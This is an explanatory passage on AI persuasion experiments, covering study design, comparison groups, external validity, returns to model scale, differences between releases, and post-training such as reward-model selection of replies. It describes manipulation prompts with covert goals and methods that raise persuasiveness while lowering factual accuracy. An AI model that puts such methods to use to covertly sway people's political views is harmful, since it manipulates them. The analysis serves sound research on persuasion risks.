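# How far experiments on AI persuasion generalise: the model, the resources, the method and the setting

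## What an AI persuasion experiment measures

An AI persuasion experiment is a randomised study of how far people's opinions move after they talk with an artificial intelligence (AI) system or read text it produced. The system is nearly always built around a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The subject is usually a political question, such as whether to raise a tax, build more houses or admit more migrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers written by over 100 independent experts, concludes that in experiments AI-generated content can match human-written content at changing beliefs, while real-world use of AI for manipulation is "documented but not yet widespread". Much of the evidence on how well AI persuades therefore comes from experiments, and interpreting it depends on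 knowing exactly what they measure.

### The standard design

The typical design comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a study of 19 models that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers recruit adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. Each recruit passes a short writing test, gives consent, supplies some demographic details and receives one political issue at random. For the first measurement, the participant answers three questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explains the answers in a text box.

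Software then randomly assigns each participant to a conversation with a model or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. The model is instructed to persuade the participant of one fixed stance. The two exchange typed messages for two to ten turns. Conversations in this study averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could stop after two turns and still be paid. Afterwards, everyone answers the same three questions again and reads a debriefing.

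A few people always leave partway through, here between 1.7% and 3.5% of those already assigned. Even this small loss could bias the result, because if the AI annoys people who disagree with it so much that they quit, those who remain will look persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this by using each missing person's first answer as their final answer, which assumes no change, and their main results held.

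The quantity that comes out is a difference between two averages:

**persuasive effect = mean opinion afterwards in the treated group − mean opinion afterwards in the control group**

The persuasive effect is measured in percentage points (pp) on the 0–100 scale. In an invented example with eight people, the four who talk with the AI start at 40, 50, 60 and 50 and finish at 55, 58, 66 and 61, so their mean rises from 50 to 60. The four in the control group start at 45, 55, 50 and 50 and finish at 47, 55, 51 and 51, so their mean rises from 50 to 51. The persuasive effect is 60 − 51 = 9 pp. The treated group's full 10 pp rise would overstate the effect, because the control group rose by 1 pp without any persuasion and the treated group presumably would have too.

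The formula doesn't include starting opinions because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the conversation. In practice, analysts still include each person's first answer in a regression, which corrects for chance differences in starting opinions and narrows the margin of error.

The 9 pp effect is a difference between average scores, so it doesn't mean that nine in every hundred people switched sides. Suppose the four treated people had finished at 40, 50, 60 and 90. Their mean would still be 60 and the effect still 9 pp, but three of them wouldn't have moved at all and the fourth would have moved 40 points. It therefore helps when researchers count switches separately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among people who began by opposing the stance, 48% of those who talked with an AI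 ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

### The comparison group

The measured size of a persuasive effect depends on the comparison group, which the experimenters choose. In their experiment comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, to exclude any effect of merely chatting with an AI. Compared with this control group, elite competitive debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points (pp). The AI moved opinion by 4.6 pp more than the debaters did, or about 12.9 pp compared with the control group. Both AI figures are correct, but 12.9 pp measures how much the AI persuades and 4.6 pp measures how much more it persuades than elite debaters, so readers need to know the comparison group to interpret either one.

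In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind team (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) instead had the control group flip over information cards that favoured one side. The study therefore measures how much more a conversation moves people than one-sided reading does. If (to invent numbers again) the cards alone moved people by 5 points and the conversation moved them by 9, the measured effect would be 4 points, whereas it would be 9 with a control group that received no persuasion. Such a figure should not be ranked against the 12.9.

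### What the experimenters hold fixed

An experiment fixes many things besides the comparison group, and describing them requires a few terms. Developers make a language model in two broad stages. *Pre-training* runs the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and gives it a broad base of information. *Post-training* is any later training, and it shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. *Compute* is the processing power used to train and run a model. Researchers often express a model's scale as *effective compute*, the estimated number of arithmetic operations in its pre-training. A *prompt* is the text that instructs the model.

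A model is also only one part of the product people use. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components. *Configuration* means everything that determines how the AI behaves in an experiment: the model version, post-training, prompt, tools and sampling settings (which control how random the wording of each reply is).

Two recent sets of experiments show how much sits behind one reported number.

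| Held fixed | Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against humans | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, with its post-training | Six models: two from OpenAI (ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6), one from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and one from xAI (Grok 4.20) | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Prompt | Persuade by providing information | Pursue a covert goal, with or without instructions to use manipulative cues |
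| Format | Typed chat, 2–10 turns | Typed chat, at least 5 turns |
| Issues | 10 UK policy stances | Public policy, finance and health |
| Participants | 6,923 people | 10,101 crowd workers in the US, UK and India |
| Comparison group | Neutral chat | One-sided information cards |
| Outcome | Agreement on a 0–100 scale; in one study, real donations | Belief on a 0–100 scale, then a commitment in principle and one with money |
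| Publication date | June 2026 | March 2026 |

The researchers let the debaters vote for the policy stances they expected to argue best, to give the humans the best chance. They gave the AI the information prompt because earlier work had found it the most effective. Both choices make sense for a contest between strong opponents, but they mean the result doesn't estimate how persuasive an ordinary chatbot would be on an ordinary topic.

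The date belongs in the table as well. In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) treats "temporal validity" as a problem in its own right and argues that knowledge decays when the thing under study changes quickly, as language models do. The 19-model study collected its data between December 2024 and May 2025, when GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 counted as frontier models. About a year later, the human-versus-AI experiments included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

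### Four claims from one number

Suppose an experiment returns 9 pp. People go on to use that number for at least four different claims:

- This configuration moves opinions by about 9 points.
- This model moves opinions by about 9 points.
- Current AI moves opinions by about 9 points.
- Nine points is roughly the most that AI could do.

The experiment directly supports only the claim about the configuration it tested, and only for the participants and issues it included. A model's persuasive effect depends on its instructions, so a claim about the model needs evidence from several prompts and formats. Even an average over several prompts depends on which prompts the researchers chose. A claim about current AI needs evidence from models by different developers, and it will become outdated as new models are released.

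The claim about the most that AI could do is different because it depends on *elicitation*, the effort researchers put into getting a model's best performance at a task. A small effect might mean that the model persuades poorly, but it might equally mean that the researchers tried only one careless prompt. So a small effect can't show that AI could do no more, although a large effect, if it holds up, shows that AI can do at least this much under these conditions.

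The average and maximum effects can differ widely within a single study. Across all the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in the 19-model study, the average effect was 9.4 pp. In the 500 conversations that their statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the observed effect was 15.9 pp. Quoting 9.4 pp as what AI can do therefore understates even what this study found. They call the 15.9 pp case a "maximal-persuasion" AI, which is fair if "maximal" covers only the models, prompts and training methods they tested. Better ones might produce a larger effect.

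Claims about society are even further from what the experiment measures. Whether "AI will swing elections" depends on how many voters would have such a conversation, whether the change would last until they vote, and what rival campaigns would be doing in the meantime. The experiment supplies the conversation and pays people to have it, so it can't show how many would have one otherwise. *How do AI models persuade?*, a plain-language account of the 19-model study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls real-world impact uncertain because nobody yet knows how far people will engage in long, fact-heavy political chats outside a survey. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests and how they perform in use, and adds that evaluations of manipulation may overestimate or underestimate persuasive effects.

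### External validity

*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for people, treatments, outcomes and settings other than those in the study. *Internal validity* is the degree to which a study shows that the treatment caused the difference within it. In *Elements of External Validity* (*American Political Science Review*, 2023), Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman criticise political scientists for working hard on internal validity while mostly only discussing external validity. Of the experimental studies the journal published from 2015 to 2019, 11% formally analysed external validity in the main text.

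Their framework starts from a plain expression for what an experiment estimates, the average over the people P in the study of

**Y(T = 1, c) − Y(T = 0, c)**

where Y is the outcome, T says whether a person received the treatment, and c is the context, meaning the place and time. To generalise is to replace one or more of these ingredients with a target, the thing the researcher actually cares about, and to ask whether the answer stays the same. In an AI persuasion study the replacements look like this:

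- *People*: voters at large, in place of adults who answer surveys on Prolific.
- *Treatments*: the chatbot a campaign would build, in place of the configuration in the study.
- *Outcomes*: a vote, or an opinion six months on, in place of a rating given minutes after the chat.
- *Contexts*: another country or another year.

The claims about a configuration, a model, current AI and the maximum differ only in the treatment, whereas a claim about society usually differs from them in all four ingredients.

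Egami and Hartman count a characteristic as part of the context, rather than a difference between people, if it doesn't vary within the study. Researchers can correct for having too few pensioners in a sample by giving the pensioners' answers more weight. But if every participant lives in Britain, they can't use weighting to estimate what happens in India, because they have no Indian data to weight. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in the US, the UK and India, found significant differences between the countries, and warned that results from one region may not generalise to others.

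Weighting works only if the researchers have measured every characteristic that influences both who joins the study and how strongly people respond. One such characteristic may be willingness to argue with a chatbot for nine minutes for a small fee, which a census doesn't record.

Egami and Hartman also separate generalising the size of an effect from generalising its direction. A campaign that wants to know whether a chatbot is worth its cost needs the size. A psychologist testing whether facts persuade people at all may need only the direction, which takes much weaker assumptions to generalise. If an effect is 9 pp in one country and 3 pp in another, its direction generalises but its size does not. To test direction, Egami and Hartman recommend deliberately including several treatments, outcomes or settings in the study and checking whether the effect has the same sign across them.

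Random assignment does not ensure that an experiment's results generalise. It determines which participants interact with the AI, which makes the two groups comparable. It has no bearing on who signed up, which outcome the researchers measured, or the country and year of the study. Some studies also randomise parts of the treatment. In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models and eight prompting strategies as well. But these came from a list the researchers had compiled, so they were not a random sample of all existing models and prompts.

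A bigger sample does not help either. That study had 76,977 participations by 42,357 people. Having a hundred times as many participations cuts the margin of error to roughly a tenth, but the result is still only a more precise estimate of the effect of those configurations on those people.

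## Which model was tested: size, developer and version

Many early papers on AI persuasion tested a single model but often presented the result as a finding about AI. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used a version of GPT-4. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi and colleagues, 2024) also used GPT-4, and *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced both. A result from either model supports a general claim about large language models only if other models would have produced much the same result.

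Researchers can check whether a result holds for other models by repeating the experiment with a different one, and a few later studies come close to this. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, ChatGPT was more persuasive than its predecessor, GPT-3, when used for political microtargeting (tailoring messages to individual voters).

Two studies of microtargeting reached results that look different but may not be. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages using each reader's personal data and compared them with untailored messages. They found no statistically significant difference, and concluded that the influence of "current LLMs" may lie in generic messages instead. The later 19-model study did find a gain from personalisation,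 of 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% interval (the usual range of uncertainty) from 0.22 to 0.64. A smaller sample could easily miss a gain that small, so the two results barely conflict. Even if they did, the model would be only one possible explanation, because the later study also used conversations instead of messages and took place in a different country.

The clearest reversal concerns campaign advertising. In 2025 a Yale-led team compared Claude 3.5 with human campaign persuasion and found no significant difference. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison in August 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Some participants watched a 30–60 second video of an advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others chatted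 with a model that argued the same thing, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. The advert raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 points, and the models raised it by 20.3 points on average. (These are shares of supporters, so they don't belong beside effects measured on a 0–100 opinion scale.)

On the other issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page. Chen and colleagues therefore reweighted the human result from the 2025 study to match the new participants. This gave 5.9 points for the advert, compared with 13.6 for the models.

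Claude 3.5 seems to have persuaded people no better than an advert, but the models that followed within about a year seem to have done better. The change of model is the most likely explanation, but this is an inference from two samples taken at different times, because no experiment randomly assigned people to Claude 3.5 or a newer model. The comparison with the advert also doesn't isolate the effect of using AI, since the advert lasted under a minute and the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words across seven turns.

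### The 19-model study

To learn how much the model matters, researchers need to test many models at once on comparable people. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in three studies, which shared the procedure already described but used different models.

| Study | Dates | Participations | Models tested without persuasion training | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 – January 2025 | 29,560 | Nine versions of Qwen1.5, three of Llama, GPT-4o | 10 for comparing models; a far larger set for a second chat with GPT-4o |
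| 2 | March – April 2025 | 27,605 | Two versions of Llama, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 697 |
| 3 | April – May 2025 | 19,812 | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | 697 |

The 76,977 mentioned earlier is the number of participations by 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. But the University of Oxford's press release, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, gives the figure as "nearly 77,000 UK participants".

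The study covered 707 issues, but every Qwen model and the middle-sized Llama argued about only ten of them. Its comparison of model sizes uses 17 models from Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and none from Anthropic or Google.

### Returns to scale

Hackenburg and colleagues measured each model's scale by its effective compute. For the open models, whose developers publish the details, their figures equal six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, has 0.5 billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. The largest, Grok-3, took an estimated 4.64 × 10²⁶ operations, about 64,000 times as many.

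They then fitted a straight line to persuasive effect against the logarithm of compute:

**persuasive effect = a + b × log₁₀(effective compute)**

Multiplying compute by ten adds one to its logarithm, so b is the gain in percentage points from a tenfold increase. Across all 17 models, the gain was 1.59 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13.

That line mixes two kinds of model. The researchers post-trained ten open models themselves, each on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, which had nothing to do with persuasion. Differences in post-training therefore can't explain why one of these models outperforms another. Among these ten, the gain was 1.83pp per tenfold increase (1.42 to 2.25). The smallest moved opinion by 1.2pp, which is hard to distinguish from zero, and the largest, Llama-3.1-405B, by 8.7pp.

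The other seven models had their developers' own post-training. Among these, the gain was 0.32pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

The seven models differ in both size and post-training, which each developer does differently and without publishing the details, so the 0.32 is not evidence that scale stops mattering once a company has trained a model properly. As an invented example, suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 2 points of persuasion. A smaller model starts from 6 points and gains 4 from its developer's post-training, for a total of 10. A model with ten times the compute starts from 8 but gains only 1, for a total of 9. Persuasion would appear to fall with scale, even though the extra compute added 2 points.

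Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen1.5-72B, one with their own uniform post-training and the other the developer's chat version. Both have the same number of parameters and the same estimated compute, but the uniform version moved opinion by 6.3pp and the developer's version by 8.7pp. This difference is larger than the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

The interval is also wide because a slope is hard to estimate from a few points close together. There are only seven developers' models, and their compute spans a factor of about 360, compared with about 5,000 for the ten open models. The interval for the developers' models includes both zero and 1.59, the slope for all the models, so the data are consistent with no return to scale at the frontier or with one as large as that for all the models.

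The Oxford press release describes model size as playing "only a modest role". That is a reasonable description of the next tenfold increase at the frontier, but an odd one of the models in the study, since the largest uniformly trained model was about seven times as persuasive as the smallest.

### Extrapolating to 100 times the compute

To estimate how persuasive a much larger model would be, Hackenburg and colleagues start from 10.6pp, their baseline for the frontier models of early 2025, and use the slope for all 17 models, which is 1.59pp per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so the predicted gain is 2 × 1.59, or about 3.2pp. The other slopes give rather different answers.

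| Slope taken from | Gain per tenfold increase (pp) | Gain at 100 times the compute (pp) | Predicted effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | 1.59 [1.07, 2.13] | 3.2 [2.1, 4.3] | 13.8 |
| Ten models with uniform post-training | 1.83 [1.42, 2.25] | 3.7 [2.8, 4.5] | 14.3 |
| Seven models as their developers released them | 0.32 [−1.18, 1.85] | 0.6 [−2.4, 3.7] | 11.2 |

The slope for all models predicts a gain five times as large as the slope for developers' models. The slope for developers' models could even be negative, since its interval includes a model with 100 times the compute being 2.4 percentage points less persuasive.

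The row for uniformly trained models gives the best estimate of the effect of compute alone, but these are open models with light post-training, and all but one are at most a sixth the size of GPT-4o. The row for developers' models covers the kind that people actually use, but its slope combines the effect of compute with that of everything else that changed between releases. Neither row can be used to predict how persuasive a future commercial model will be, because a company that uses 100 times the compute will almost certainly change its post-training too.

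The intervals also assume that the straight line continues beyond the data, and there are hints that it may not. For the uniformly trained models, a flexible curve predicted left-out results slightly better than the straight line did, though not by enough for Hackenburg and colleagues to prefer it. Within the Llama family, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added 2.7pp for about nine times the compute, while going from 70 billion to 405 billion added 0.75pp for about six times the compute. The second gain is small enough to be noise, so this is only weak evidence that the line flattens among the largest models, where the extrapolation starts.

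The other problem is that nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the closed models took to train. For GPT-4o and Grok-3, Hackenburg and colleagues used estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. For GPT-4.5, they multiplied Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, a ratio industry insiders had suggested. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves a model by 0.3 on the logarithmic compute scale. That matters little for a line fitted to all 17 models, which span nearly five units, but it matters more for the developers' models, which span only about two and a half.

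### Static messages and "diminishing returns"

An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers seems to show that scale matters less. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages, each about 150 to 250 words long, on ten US political issues. In April and May 2024 they showed the messages to American adults, in an experiment with 25,982 participants, and compared the readers' opinions with those of a control group that read nothing persuasive. A model of average size in the sample moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then frontier models, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop.

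The researchers described this as "sharply diminishing returns", and *PNAS* published the paper in 2025 as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. The 19-model study, by contrast, reports that scale "may deliver reliable increases in persuasiveness". Both descriptions are accurate, because both studies found that persuasion rises in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. Each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points, so each additional parameter adds less than the one before. If going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds about 3 points, adding another 3 takes a model of 700 billion.

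The slopes need converting to the same unit before they can be compared. The static-message study gives a gain of 1.26pp per unit of the *natural* logarithm of parameters. A tenfold increase is 2.3 such units, so ten times the parameters gives a gain of about 2.9pp. The conversation study measured compute instead, which also depends on the amount of training data. If developers keep the data fixed, ten times the parameters needs ten times the compute, so the gain is also 2.9pp per tenfold increase in compute. If they increase the data in proportion, it needs a hundred times the compute, and the gain per tenfold increase in compute is 1.45pp. The conversation study's figures (1.59 and 1.83) are between these two.

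These numbers don't support the suggestion by Hackenburg and colleagues that conversation may bring greater returns to scale than static messages do. The Qwen models with uniform post-training offer a rough check, because they varied much more in size than in training data. In conversation they gained about 2.3pp for every tenfold increase in parameters, which is no better than the 2.9pp for static messages. The experiments also differed in country and issues, so nobody has compared the two slopes properly.

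The static-message study offers a possible explanation for why larger models were more persuasive. The researchers scored each message on "task completion", meaning whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 were not persuasive at all. Once the analysis adjusted for this score, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Length, readability, moral language and emotional language did not reliably predict persuasion. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves some caution, but it is plausible that very small models are less persuasive because they can't write a coherent paragraph on an issue such as veterans' healthcare.

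If that is right, a slope fitted to small models mostly measures improvement from incoherence to competence. Frontier models had already reached the maximum score in 2024, so on this account making them larger would help little. The researchers therefore expected an "imminent ceiling" for static messages.

The 19-model study suggests that models had not yet reached the ceiling in conversation. GPT-4o from August 2024 moved opinion by about 8.6 percentage points in conversation, and several later models did better. GPT-4o could almost certainly already write coherent sentences, so something other than basic competence was still making models more persuasive.

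How much model size helps also depends on the topic. In the static-message study, persuasion rose by an average of 1.26pp per logarithmic unit of model size, with a standard deviation of 0.87pp across issues. Size therefore barely helped on some issues and helped about twice as much as average on others. Veterans' healthcare was among the issues where it helped most, and affirmative action was among those where it helped little.

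### One name, two versions

A persuasion result for one release of GPT-4o may not hold for another. The third study of the 19-model experiment tested the releases of 6 August 2024 and 27 March 2025, which have the same estimated compute according to Epoch AI. Compared with the control group, the older release moved opinion by 8.62pp and the newer one by 11.76pp.

The plain versions of the two releases scored 8.62pp and 11.76pp, a gap of 3.14pp, but the paper's headline figure for the version effect is 3.50pp. The headline figure comes from a head-to-head test that also includes conversations in which a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict persuasion, picked the best of several candidate replies. In those conversations the releases scored 8.89pp and 12.74pp, a gap of 3.85pp. The average of the two gaps is 3.50pp. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the head-to-head test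 to plain versions, the difference was 3.15pp.

The choice between the pooled and plain-version figures affects one of the paper's most striking claims, that the difference between the two GPT-4o releases exceeded the predicted gain from 100 times more compute. That predicted gain is 3.19 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded slope. The pooled difference is larger, at 3.50 points, but the plain-version difference is slightly smaller, at 3.15. The plain versions are the fairer comparison because the prediction is for models without persuasion training, and they show a gain from the GPT-4o update about equal to that predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute. With either figure, the difference is about twice the predicted gain from a tenfold increase.

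The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than two larger models. It beat GPT-4.5 by 1.26 percentage points and Grok-3 by 2.72 percentage points, both statistically significant differences, even though GPT-4.5 used an estimated five to six times the compute of GPT-4o and Grok-3 about twelve times.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between releases to post-training. This is the natural explanation, but it assumes that OpenAI kept the underlying model the same, which outsiders can't verify. For someone using the result, the exact cause matters less than the size of the gap. Two teams could run careful experiments on "GPT-4o" half a year apart, measure persuasive effects of 8.6 and 11.8, and mistakenly attribute the difference to their participants. The share of claims that an AI fact-checker rated as accurate was also 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer release.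 Results about GPT-4o's persuasiveness or honesty therefore need a release date.

### Newer models and ageing results

By October 2026 none of the models in these experiments is at the frontier, partly because research takes time. The 19-model study was published seven months after its data collection ended. Chen and colleagues began an experiment in August 2025 with what they considered the most advanced models available, but newer ones overtook them almost at once. They therefore ran a second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 participants, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. Their paper came out in March 2026, and by the autumn newer models had overtaken these too. The 2026 contest against expert debaters used somewhat newer models, but they are no longer at the frontier either.

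In the November experiment, each model argued against the view the participant already held on immigration or the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted the share of people taking its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Chen and colleagues call this ranking stable because Claude also came first in August and Grok generally came last.

The 95% intervals implied by the published margins are very wide, at about 9 to 29 points for Claude and 6 to 18 for Grok, but they overstate the uncertainty about the ranking. Much of the width arises because all the models did better on some combinations of issue and side than on others. On the minimum wage alone, the estimates are much tighter, with Claude at 16.7 points and Grok at 10.7, and their intervals don't overlap. Claude's lead over Grok therefore looks real on that issue, while the order of GPT-5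 and Gemini 3 is unclear. Claude's first place also depended on the instructions, since GPT-5 came out ahead of it when the prompt simply asked the models to persuade.

Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability are driving a substantial increase in persuasiveness. Their own ranking fits this poorly, because Grok 4 was the weakest persuader of the four despite scoring 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge and reasoning. According to xAI, that was about double the score of OpenAI's o3 a few months earlier. General capability may well help, as compute does, but the differences between developers are large enough to hide its effect in a comparison of four models.

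Comparing the two experiments directly doesn't measure progress either, because the task changed. In August the models argued for a policy to everyone, including people who already agreed with it, while in November they argued only with people who held the opposite view. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 22.4 points in August and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gained 19.3 in November. That drop doesn't show that Claude became less persuasive, since Grok 4 took part both times and its figure also fell, from 18.8 to 12.0.

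Grok 4's results show how much scores can change when the model stays the same. The 19-model study has a steadier example in the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Its plain version scored 8.43, 8.45 and 8.62pp in the three studies, which spanned five months and used different sets of issues. When a reference model's scores are this steady, researchers can be much more confident that a new model's higher score is due to the model. Experiments on future models could include an old one for the same purpose. An open model such as Llama-3.1-405B would be the safest choice, since anyone can keep a copy, whereas a closed model is available only as long as its developer chooses to run it.

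## Training and computation spent on persuasion

Developers post-train their commercial models to be useful assistants, so an experiment on a model as released measures how well a general assistant argues when asked to. The result is weak evidence of how well the same model would argue after a campaign or a government had spent money on making it persuasive. In the 19-model study, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters moved opinion by 5.9 percentage points after ordinary chat training, and by 9.0 points when a reward model chose its replies.

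Anyone who wants a more persuasive AI can spend computation at several stages:

- *Pre-training* costs the most and improves the model at nearly everything, including persuasion.
- *Persuasion post-training* uses records of what has moved people before. It trains either the persuading model itself or a second model that scores its replies.
- *Computation at reply time* happens after the participant has sent a message. The system can write several replies and send the best one, reason at length before answering, or search the web for evidence.

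### Copying successes and choosing between replies

In the second of their three studies, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two methods of persuasion post-training. One was *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model further to imitate chosen examples. The examples came from the first study. The researchers discarded conversations with models that were less persuasive than a single written message from GPT-4o. For the rest, they predicted each participant's final opinion from their first opinion, the issue and personal details such as age and party. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which people had finished furthest above the prediction. For example, they would keep the conversation of someone predicted to finish at 55 who finished at 75, but probably not that of someone predicted to finish at 80 who finished at 82. This left about 9,300 conversations for training.

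The other method used a reward model. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first study, each cut off at various points, to predict how far the person's opinion would move by the end. They also trained it to predict the person's next message and ratings of the conversation, to stop it from fitting its examples too closely. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies to every message, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This method leaves the persuading model unchanged, so it also works on closed models that outsiders can't retrain.

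Some standard statistics show when choosing between replies should help. Take a conversation with only one reply, and suppose the candidates' persuasive effects follow a bell curve. The expected gain is then roughly

**gain = m × r × s**

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' effects, r is the correlation between the scores and the true effects, and m depends on the number of candidates. With 12 candidates m is about 1.63, and with 20 it is about 1.87. If (to invent numbers) the effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and the scores correlate with them at 0.5, choosing from 12 gains about 1.6 points. If the candidates are nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the same scorer gains only 0.3. Adding candidates helps slowly, whereas more varied candidates or a better scorer help in direct proportion.

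### Results for the Llama models

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a small and a large version of Llama 3.1 with each method alone, with both, and with neither. The table shows the persuasive effect of each combination in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary chat training | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

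Across both models, the reward model added 2.32pp (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). Fine-tuning added 0.26pp (interval −0.17 to 0.69), so it may have had no effect. The two methods showed no sign of working better or worse together.

The selection of examples may explain why fine-tuning had so little effect on persuasiveness. A person who moves 20 points more than predicted may have heard an excellent argument or may have answered carelessly the first time, and the selection method doesn't separate these cases. Fine-tuning also used only the apparent successes, whereas the reward model was trained on failures too. Although fine-tuning didn't make the models noticeably more persuasive, it did change them, raising the share of their claims rated accurate by 4.9 percentage points.

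The reward model lowered that share by 2.2 percentage points and raised the number of fact-checkable claims by 1.15 per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the extra claims as part of the evidence that information drives persuasion. But when they compared prompts, they estimated that each extra claim goes with only 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rate may not carry over from prompts to individual replies, but the reward model seems to have selected for something besides the number of claims.

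According to the paper's abstract, post-training boosted persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". That figure matches the small Llama model's rise from 5.93 to 8.97. The same calculation gives 28% for the large model, so 51% is the best result in the experiment rather than a typical gain from training.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the small 8B model with its reward model as equal or superior to GPT-4o from August 2024. "Equal" is the safer reading, because GPT-4o scored 8.55pp in the same study, with an interval from 7.30 to 9.79 that includes the 8B model's 8.97. The result is still remarkable because the 8B model used about a fiftieth of GPT-4o's estimated pre-training compute.

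The researchers conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. This is plausible, but the system they tested used a version of GPT-4o as its scorer, which had to judge 12 replies at every turn, and its training data came from tens of thousands of paid conversations. Not counting the scorer, writing 12 replies with an 8-billion-parameter model takes only about a quarter of the computation of writing one reply of the same length with a 405-billion-parameter model. Someone without access to a large model would need a small scorer, and this experiment doesn't show that one would work nearly as well.

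### Smaller gains on developers' models

The reward model increased persuasiveness much less in models that their developers had post-trained. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it on three of these models in the second study, with 12 candidate replies, and on four in the third, with 20.

| Model | Study | As released (pp) | With reward model (pp) | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
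| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

The average gain was −0.08pp in the second study and +0.80pp in the third. These results don't clearly conflict, because the second study had only about 4,000 participants for this comparison, compared with nearly 18,000 in the third, and its interval (−1.05 to 0.88) includes the third study's result. Weighting each study by its precision gives a gain of +0.63pp, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.05. The method therefore probably helps developers' models, but about a quarter as much as it helped the Llama models. The move from 12 candidates to 20 can't explain much of the difference between the studies, since it raises the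 gain by only about 15% under the bell-curve formula.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training makes a model's replies more alike, which leaves the scorer less to choose from. In the formula, s is smaller. Another possibility is that r is smaller, because the scorer can distinguish a muddled reply from a competent one but ranks a dozen competent ones poorly. If the replies are too similar, an operator could fix that by prompting for more variety, but this would help much less if the problem is the scorer's ranking.

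A result from one kind of model therefore does not reliably predict the result from the other. A researcher who tested the reward model only on Llama would expect it to add over 2 points to GPT-4o, while one who ran only the second study's test on commercial models would conclude that it was useless.

### Why a better method might gain more

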